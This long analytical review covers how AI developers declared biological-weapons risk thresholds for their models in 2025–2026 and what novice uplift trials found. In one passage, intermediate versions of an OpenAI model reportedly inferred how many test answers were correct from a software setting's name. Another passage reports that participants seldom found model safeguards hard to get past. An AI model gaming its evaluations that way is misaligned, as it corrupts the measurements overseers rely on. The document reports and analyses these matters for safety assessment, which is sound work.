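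The policy documents support part of each account. The May 2025 version defines CBRN-4, as the company said, but contains no detailed warning tests. On 31 March 2025, according to the policy's changelog, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance because it "would add unnecessary complexity". That was less than eight weeks before the release and five months after the revision the spokesperson cited. The summary on Anthropic's public version-history page mentions a new commitment to review the thresholds, but not the commitment it replaced.

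The practical effect on Claude Opus 4 was probably small, because Anthropic did test the model against CBRN-4 and published the results. The change to the security standard mattered more, and Lovely later called it the more significant retreat. Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company could alter its commitments at any time, since the board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither change needed approval from a regulator or anyone else with the power to hold Anthropic to its earlier wording. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it said ASL-3 had proved feasible, but the standard it had implemented was narrower than the one in force at the start of May 2025.

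## August 2025 to late 2026: later models and other developers

In the fourteen months after July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI applied the same kinds of protections to a series of stronger models. OpenAI still described its biological classification as a precaution in September 2026. That month Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that one of its models could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. It used more guarded wording for its next leading model a few weeks later.

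### OpenAI from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the July statement almost word for word. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, as High, again without definitive evidence. It also described the model as near the High threshold, which suggests that the company did not believe the model had clearly crossed it.

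GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026. In the overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra's biological ability reaches the High level, but in the detailed section it concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High". It added that wet-lab uplift studies, in which people do real laboratory work with and without a model, might change this. The detailed version is probably OpenAI's actual position, because it comes with the reasoning. OpenAI attached no such reservation to its finding that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it evidently claims that a model has crossed a threshold when it thinks the evidence is good enough.

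OpenAI used four sets of questions in its biological decision. For three, it set the threshold at a strong expert's score (roughly the 80th percentile). For the fourth, on tacit knowledge, it used the score that the experts' most common answers would have earned.

| Questions | OpenAI's line | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 on virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
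| 108 open-ended, on published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 on unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused more questions on some of these sets than earlier models had, so OpenAI also reported an upper bound that counts every refusal as a correct answer. It warned that the large jumps in some of its scores came mostly from safety training. On the tacit-knowledge questions, Astra passes only if refusals count as correct. It answered 38 of the 60 correctly and refused or sidestepped 16. If it had answered those 16 as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 86%, so it probably should count as passing.

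OpenAI said that this set and the one on unpublished protocols may both have become too easy to be informative, and it is considering retiring them. Without them, Astra's only clear pass is on the virology questions. But in April 2025, when OpenAI rated o3 below High, o3 had scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses the same strict marking. That score would have passed the threshold OpenAI used for Astra. On the protocol questions, Astra scored about the same as the 43% OpenAI originally reported for o3, although the test conditions differed. OpenAI's question sets therefore provide little evidence about whether a novice could do more with Astra than with o3.

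SecureBio's outside tests found clearer progress, mostly on long computer tasks. Astra's helpful-only version reproduced biological AI models from published papers to 83% of their reported performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent had failed to run a protein-design program. The Astra versions were the first models SecureBio had tested to produce usable protein designs within the task's limits.

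Results on written questions were mixed. Astra set a new high of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test but did worse than Sol on World-Class Biology, with 61.6% against 67.6%. The two scored almost the same on a test of whether a model can design around DNA screening. One of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both of that test's criteria, but the expert who reviewed it doubted it would be efficient or reliable enough in practice. Most of these gains would be more useful to a trained scientist who works with biological software than to a beginner in a laboratory.

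OpenAI had stronger evidence for ruling out Critical biological capability, which means being able to help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or to complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Astra scored below OpenAI's thresholds on all four tests, which ask models to predict laboratory results such as how changes to a protein affect its function. It came closest on a test of how well variants of a harmless virus shell assemble, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6, no better than Sol's 0.529. The thresholds are provisional, and OpenAI set them partly by asking 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test after noticing that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a software setting.

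### Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's first release after Claude Opus 4, added almost no evidence. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August, describes ASL-3 as "a precautionary measure" and refers readers to the May decision. Anthropic's policy required a full assessment only if a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) on risk-relevant tests, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so a full assessment wasn't required. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests and kept the ASL-3 label.

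Anthropic soon extended ASL-3 to its mid-sized models. It had released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 in May 2025, but it applied ASL-3 to Sonnet 4.5 that autumn and did the same for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's justification changed with Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, when the company wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". Its fuller explanation was more modest than that phrase suggests. Opus 4.5 had outperformed earlier models on some biological tests and roughly matched them on the rest, and Anthropic concluded that ASL-3 safeguards were "appropriate", which they could be even if the model had not crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

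Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had nevertheless both passed 0.8, the score Anthropic had set for ruling the danger in, on both long-form virology tasks. Opus 4 had passed it on only one. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 and 0.88, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 and 0.912. Anthropic described Opus 4.5 as exceeding Sonnet 4.5 on each task, but its score on the first was lower. As in May, these scores are the best of five attempts, so they overstate what a beginner could rely on.

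Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.5 card that passing a rule-in test does not automatically mean that a model meets the threshold, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on all the evidence. That is a reasonable way to treat imperfect tests, but it means that no score announced in advance would by itself have moved the company from taking a precaution to concluding that a model met the threshold.

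### An uplift trial with experts

The tests Anthropic listed for ASL-3 in November 2025 were all automated. Its uplift trial was for the higher threshold, CBRN-4, so it recruited people with doctorates rather than novices. They were asked to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme, which counted up to 18 critical failures.

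| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the model | 40.3% | 49.8% | 66.8% |
| Average critical failures | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 |
| Uplift over internet only | 1.32 times | 1.82 times | 1.97 times |

Before the trial, Anthropic had decided that an uplift of more than 2 times, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing ability. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the uplift threshold. The published figures imply that the internet-only group averaged about 34%, so one more percentage point in the Opus 4.5 group's average would have been enough to cross it.

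The ratio may also understate the improvement over Opus 4. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, which probably helped both groups. The internet-only group in the Opus 4 trial averaged about 27%, which puts the gap between people with and without the model at roughly 22 percentage points. In the Opus 4.5 trial the gap was 33 points, but the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97. But the extra days may also have given people more time to get useful work out of the model, in which case part of the wider gap is due to the longer schedule.

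The critical failures matter more to the question of whether novices could make a weapon. Anthropic noted that even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and experts using its best model still averaged almost six. Novices would presumably make more. This is some evidence against the most alarming reading of the ASL-3 label, although Anthropic had chosen a hard virus, and a novice might attempt something easier.

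Anthropic was less sure about CBRN-4 than it had been in May. It wrote that the case for placing Opus 4.5 below the threshold was "less clear" than it would like, yet elsewhere in the same card it judged current models to be "significantly far away" from it. An expert in bioengineering and biosecurity who spent two days with Opus 4.5 reported that the model, unlike its predecessors, produced some credible ideas for enhanced threats. Anthropic also said it knew too little about state weapons programmes to say which abilities would make a difference to them, partly because relevant information is restricted.

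### The thresholds of 2026: CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic replaced both thresholds when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2* of an unofficial online summary of a later system card, the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company now publishes risk reports as well as system cards, and it expected to issue a risk report every three to six months. A risk report covers all the company's models and examines their risks in more depth than a system card, which mainly assesses what a single model can do.

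The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, from the same unofficial summary, defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

CB-1 is close to the CBRN-3 threshold that triggered ASL-3 in 2025. Both cover "significant" help to the same kind of person, but CB-1 leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and requires that the weapon could do catastrophic damage. The change made little practical difference because Anthropic's tests had already concentrated on biological weapons of that kind. A model that actually had CB-1 capabilities would almost certainly have met the old threshold too.

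Anthropic had changed CB-2 again by the end of May 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, compares the two versions in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier version focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The later one requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the later wording seems harder to meet. For example, a model that halved the time a competent team needed but could not replace the team's best scientist might have met the earlier description, but would not meet the later one.

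In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions. According to the system card, *Claude Fable 5*, the company thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. That position would have been considerably harder to defend under the earlier wording.

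### Whether Anthropic found that a model had reached CB-1

On CB-1 itself, the company's statements changed from model to model. The table sets them beside OpenAI's.

| Date | Model | Developer's wording | Main biological evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" | Voluntary automated tests |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | High, without "definitive evidence" | Model near the High threshold |
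| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | 0.89 and 0.88 on the virology tasks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3, from "demonstrated capabilities" | 0.845 and 0.912 on the virology tasks; uplift of 1.97 times for experts |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 "likely crossed" (unofficial summary) | Specific advice that could save experts time |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "Treat the model as having" CB-1 | Significant help to well-resourced groups |
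| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "We judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" | Automated and human-run tests |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Precautionarily treated as High" | Above the line on three of four question sets |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | "Treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" | Automated scores close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | "Treat" as meeting CB-1 | Four automated tests |

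The phrase about Mythos Preview, "likely crossed", is a heading in the unofficial summary and may not be Anthropic's own wording. The reason given under that heading is that the model could save even experts substantial time, which does not by itself show that it could help a beginner succeed.

Anthropic made its firmest statement about Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with the publicly available Fable 5.1. It wrote "we judge that the model has" the CB-1 capability, which is a claim about the model, rather than "we treat the model as having" it, which is a decision about safeguards. However, the card's summary explains CB-1 more loosely than the definition does, as being able to "meaningfully help" someone synthesize a known weapon, and does not mention deployment. Anthropic also says the judgement is uncertain, so it falls well short of demonstrating that novices could carry out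 an attack.

For Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, Anthropic returned to the wording it had used for Mythos 5 and, in July, for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic (2026) reported in a public summary that it had deployed Opus 5.5 with ASL-3 protections, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". This wording describes a precaution and does not commit Anthropic to the view that Opus 5.5 has those capabilities. Still, Anthropic probably thinks that both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are above CB-1, since it would be odd to believe that Mythos 5.1 was but that Opus 5.5, which it called its new leading model, was not.

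A developer can "treat" a model as CB-1 even if it believes the model gives novices little help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this. It still protected Sonnet 5 with the safeguards it later used for Haiku 5.5, a small model that it treats as meeting CB-1. A reader who saw only the classification could easily overestimate how capable Anthropic thought these models were.

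Anthropic has little practical reason to resolve the ambiguity. Once it protects a model as though it had reached CB-1, proof that the model had done so would not change the safeguards, and a convincing trial with novices takes money and months of work. The clearest example is Haiku 5.5. Anthropic ran only automated tests of its biological abilities, reasoning that the model was not at the frontier, and applied the CB-1 protections anyway. This is sensible risk management, but it means that the number of models under these protections can keep growing without any new evidence about what novices can do.

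Anthropic's harder decisions now concern CB-2. It judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached that threshold, but still gave it broader safeguards than Opus 5. These also restrict biology research that could serve either medicine or an attack. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* emphasises how much Anthropic's CB-2 assessment depends on tests run by people. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Automated tests can also rank models strangely. On one part of a test about RNA, Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though Anthropic considered it less able than either to help develop new weapons.

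### Other developers and open-weight models

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and found no human uplift trial from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. OpenAI had published its GPT-4 experiment in 2024, so the comparison seems to have covered only recent models. OpenAI also published its novice quizzes with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Companies without an uplift trial may still have run other biological tests. OpenAI, for example, had tested o3 with several question sets, without measuring how much the model helped people.

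In August 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reported that the model had enough technical knowledge, in some scenarios and at some stages, to reach the company's early alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google sets its alert thresholds below the level of ability that it considers critical, so that it has time to respond. The announcement therefore did not claim that the model had reached the critical level. Three leading developers had now raised similar concerns within about three months.

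Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot monitor how people use it or ban them from using it. Other people can also train away its refusals, and if someone later finds a dangerous ability, the developer cannot recall the copies. The safety of the release therefore depends on what the model can do after someone deliberately modifies it.

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. As a test before the release, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at biological tasks, as a well-equipped attacker might, and let it browse the web. The fine-tuned model still did not reach OpenAI's High threshold, and it performed worse than o3.

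This was a more demanding test than removing a model's refusals, and the result is reassuring, but only relative to o3. OpenAI used o3 as a reference point partly because it had rated o3 below High, and the published evidence had not clearly justified that rating. If o3 could already have given a novice meaningful help, a somewhat weaker model might do so too, and OpenAI could not add safeguards to copies that people had already downloaded.

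## 2025 and 2026: trials of whether models help novices

Neither declaration was based on a laboratory trial in which novices used the new model. Sceptics objected that written and computer-based tests leave out tacit knowledge and access to a laboratory, which they regard as the main obstacles to making a biological weapon.

### The two objections and the replies

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, gives a typical version of the first objection in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. He points out that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. When an experiment fails, the person must also work out why and what to change next time.

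Epoch AI thought sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of physical skill, since expert virologists did not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. It also argued that models' high scores on questions about other kinds of tacit knowledge should carry some weight even with people who consider tacit knowledge the main barrier.

The second objection concerns equipment. Virologists cited by Epoch AI say that making synthetic viruses requires a well-equipped molecular virology laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. One reply is that many people already have access to such a laboratory, legally or not. This only partly answers the objection, because most of them have more training than the novices in the companies' thresholds, though a student or junior technician might have access and still count as a novice. Another reply is that an attacker may not need such a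 laboratory, but experts dispute this.

Anthropic answered the objections about equipment and tacit knowledge in September 2025. It argued that cheaper made-to-order DNA, standard kits and easily available machines had lowered the physical barriers. It also distinguished skills that are hard to describe from practical tips that scientists pass on but leave out of written protocols. It argued that a model could supply many of these tips and, unlike a web page, respond when something goes wrong. Anthropic accepted that it would worry less if every novice failed in the laboratory for lack of tacit knowledge, and it had a small experiment relevant to that question.

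### Anthropic's pilot of 2024

In 2024, eight people carried out basic biology protocols in a real laboratory, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, even those without Claude, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested.

The pilot had little chance of detecting uplift. If the two groups had four people each, the difference on a pass-or-fail task would have been statistically significant only if everyone with Claude had succeeded and everyone without it had failed. The internet group did too well for that to happen. Its results are slightly more informative about tacit knowledge, because they show that some beginners can follow a simple protocol without a teacher. But simple protocols need the least tacit knowledge, so sceptics had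 little reason to change their minds. Anthropic said the pilot gave no strong evidence for or against uplift.

Anthropic also announced that it was co-sponsoring a much larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. The company expected the results of the group without a model to indicate how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds beginners back, and the difference between that group and the group with a model to measure uplift.

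### The laboratory trial of summer 2025

The larger study was almost certainly the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026), since the paper lists both organisations among its funders. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial.

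One of the trial's senior authors explained why it was run in a post for the research organisation METR (2026). By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could outperform 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest mainly from the humanities. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. Over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours.

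The tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the first of five tasks, participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the fifth task was measuring RNA. The researchers gave participants goals and an inventory that included unneeded materials, but no instructions. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, and the staff who marked the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

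People in the model group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They also got GPT-5 for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. ChatGPT agent is not among the models the paper names. The models ran without safety classifiers. They may still have been trained to refuse some requests, so they were not necessarily helpful-only models, but participants worked with harmless materials and probably met few refusals.

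Four people with models and five people without them completed all three core tasks. The table compares this result with two predictions. Hong and colleagues based one on a pilot, and the other came from a survey of specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Completed all three core tasks | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
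| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4%, or about 31 people | 18.8%, or about 14 people |
| Survey forecast | 27.0%, or about 21 people | 12.0%, or about 9 people |
| Result | 5.2%, or 4 people | 6.6%, or 5 people |

Both predictions overestimated the novices' ability as well as the models' help. In the internet group, about half as many people finished as forecast in the survey.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

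Only nine people finished, five of them in the internet group, so the trial could detect only a large effect. For the test that Hong and colleagues used to give a p-value below 5%, at least 13 of the 77 people in the model group would have had to finish. That is 16.9%, or about 2.6 times the rate in the internet group, so a model that doubled a novice's chances could easily have produced a result that was not significant.

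Hong and colleagues calculated the trial's chance of detecting effects of different sizes, expressed as odds ratios. The internet group had five successes and 71 failures, so its odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about 0.07. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 0.14, or between nine and ten completions among the 77 people with models. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An odds ratio of 3 would mean about 13 completions, with a 73% chance of detection. These chances are probably a little too high, because the exact test that the researchers applied to the results is stricter than most approximations.

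The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of completing the work by about three-quarters or multiplying them by 2.6.

For a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They estimated that people with language models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that language models help at all. If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28 would succeed with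 a language model.

The trial team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, expresses "some confidence that there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means three times or more. The upper end of both intervals is also slightly below 2.8, the highest uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable in February 2025 for a real-world trial. By that standard, the mid-2025 models look acceptable without safety classifiers. But the comparison is rough, because Anthropic's limit concerned acquiring a weapon, while the trial covered a few laboratory skills under supervision.

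Uplift in the laboratory also need not raise the risk of an attack by the same amount. In the survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. The trial may have informed them, or they may only have moved towards the group, as forecasters tend to do.

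### Signs of partial help

People with models did best on growing cells, with 53 of 77 succeeding (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 in the internet group (55.3%). The p-value was 0.059, just short of significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without, a significant difference. The model group also finished this task about six days earlier on average. These results call for some caution because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, and people who keep attending may differ between the groups.

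The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because scientists usually learn from a mentor how to keep cultures sterile and judge their health by eye. But more than half of the internet group succeeded. This is much better evidence than Anthropic's pilot that the need for tacit knowledge does not always stop a novice. However, participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This suggests that physical skill did matter, and that watching someone teaches it better than reading a chatbot's description.

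Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead can persist through the task without further help from the model. A separate analysis gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

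The model group was ahead at every step except the last step of assembling DNA. For that step, participants had to compare genetic sequences on a computer and choose the right pieces before they started work at the bench. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, although this is where they should have been most useful if a lack of physical skill had been the only obstacle. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

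### Wrong choices before the laboratory work began

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined this failure more closely in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis published on 6 November 2026. They drew on the participants' laboratory notebooks, transcripts of their conversations with models, and records of what they did and when.

According to the original count, 60 of the 77 people in the model group requested materials for assembling DNA, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 produced the correct result. Most people therefore seem to have had a workable plan but failed to carry it out in the lab, as the tacit-knowledge objection would predict.

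Rodriguez and colleagues found that many people in the group of 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. They recounted using the pieces in each person's last attempt:

| What happened to the 77 people in the model group | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
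| Used the right pieces and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So 31 people had made a mistake that laboratory skill could not have fixed. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% rate from the original count.

The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and some who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is a rough upper estimate of how much perfect advice at this stage could have helped, and even then most of the 77 would not have finished.

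These numbers count what participants did, not what the models told them. A participant may have ignored good advice or left out information the model needed. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that this may partly explain the low uplift. Measuring how much the bad advice reduced uplift would also require the same recount for the internet group, who had to choose from the same pieces without a model's help.

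Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much worse. The researchers expect that new trials could find more uplift. SecureBio has some stake in this conclusion, since it develops tests on which models do well, and the laboratory trial had raised doubts about how much can be learned about novices from such tests. But the recount is based on the participants' own notebooks, and Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models made errors of this kind.

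The reanalysis weakens the argument that the trial proved that tacit knowledge is important. Much of the failure came from errors in reasoning that a better model can avoid, so this obstacle may disappear as models improve. But 17 people failed even with a workable plan, which suggests that practical obstacles remain when the advice is right.

### A trial on computers

Models helped much more in a trial that involved no laboratory work. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of questions and computer tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers.

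Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the coding and agent tasks, usually one each, with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it.

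Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, or about 3.4 times. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe people with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. Starting from 5% accuracy, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives about 18%. The two measures are fairly close here because accuracy was low. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to only about 81%, or 1.6 times. The laboratory trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so it is comparable to the 3.4 rather than the 4.16.

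The gains varied widely from one set of tasks to another. These are average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | No baseline |
| Long-form virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | No baseline |

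Zhang and colleagues had expert baselines for four question sets. Novices with models beat the experts on three of them and did worse on the fourth, which covers molecular biology. The comparison may be a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Long-form virology was the only set that showed no gain, even though it shares its name with the tasks on which Claude Opus 4 had passed Anthropic's rule-in line. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper describing the method behind the task. They suspect that this removed most of the searching, which models are useful for, and left participants with a paper to interpret. The models did not receive the paper and had to find suitable sources themselves. The researchers had also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The result fits the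 idea that models help novices by finding the right source for them, but the task had too many problems to establish this.

Unlike the laboratory trial, this one used models with their ordinary safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the people with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because people who mentioned no difficulty may not have tested the limits, and SecureBio had kept explicitly hazardous material out of the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants also never used Claude Opus 4, whose ASL-3 classifiers had blocked most of that test when Anthropic tried them on it.

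The UK AI Security Institute's findings also mostly concern written work. According to Hindustan Times, the institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. That finding doesn't show whether novices could carry out the protocols. Hong and colleagues cite the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* among the earlier hands-on studies, which they describe as rare and as small (ten or fewer people), short, or both. Such studies could miss a moderate effect even more easily than Hong and colleagues' own trial.

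### Why the results differ

Both trials used models from the first half of 2025, so the age of the models explains little of the gap between a large gain on computer tasks and no clear gain in the laboratory. Model age matters more when comparing either trial with the 2023 experiments or with models from late 2026.

A more important difference is how the trials measured success. In the trial on computers, people with a model still answered wrongly more than 80% of the time, but each additional right answer raised the average. In the laboratory, a novice had to get a series of steps right, and one wrong piece of DNA was enough to ruin an attempt. Average scores on separate questions can therefore improve a lot while almost nobody becomes able to complete the full process. Anthropic's planning trial had a similar result. The plans were better, but every one had at least one critical failure.

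The baselines also differed. Ten people without a scientific background could answer very few advanced virology questions alone, so a modest number of extra right answers produced a large ratio. In the laboratory, more than half of the internet group could already grow cells, so the ratio for that task could not exceed about 1.8. The core sequence had no such limit, but too few people completed it for the trial to detect anything except a very large effect.

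The number of participants is a poor guide to how much evidence each trial provides. Hong and colleagues had almost three times as many people as Zhang and colleagues, but their main result depends on nine completions. Zhang and colleagues could measure the average gain more precisely because they collected many answers from a few people, but their written tests depended on ten people, who might not be typical of novices. Neither trial gives a reliable estimate of uplift for the rare, unusually capable and persistent novice whom OpenAI's experts considered the real threat. Before either trial appeared, Epoch AI warned that a laboratory study could underestimate uplift because real attackers have more time and stronger motives, or overestimate it by providing a laboratory that an attacker would have to find or build. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and their participants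 never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project.

People in both trials often got less help from the models than the models could provide. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using them, but 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, even though much of the work depended on judging results by eye. Using the models more did not predict success at growing cells. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the novices averaged 0.253 and the best model 0.492. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

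Copying the model's answers works well on a test where the model is usually better than the user. In the laboratory trial it would have failed when novices had to choose DNA, because the models' confident answers were often wrong and novices could not tell. If later models make fewer such mistakes and handle vague questions better, as Rodriguez and colleagues report, novices could get more useful help without getting better at asking for it or checking it.

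## What kind of date a precautionary declaration can give

Anthropic and OpenAI put their safeguards in place long before the two trials of 2025 produced results. The declarations and the trials are consistent with each other, because "the date when AI began to pose a serious biological risk" can refer to at least five different events, which may be years apart.

### Five events that could count as the onset

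| Event | Evidence that would date it | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer can no longer rule the capability out | The developer's statements and test results | May 2025 for Anthropic, July 2025 for OpenAI |
| A model has the capability | Novices succeed with a helpful-only version | Disputed |
| A trial shows uplift | A controlled experiment with a clear result | 2026 for computer tasks; no clear result for laboratory work |
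| A malicious user can get the help despite safeguards | A jailbreak of a capable model, stolen weights, or a capable open-weight model | Unknown while the capability itself is in dispute |
| Someone uses the help in an attempt or attack | Chat records, a criminal investigation or an intelligence finding | None of the cases Anthropic published in September 2026 qualifies |

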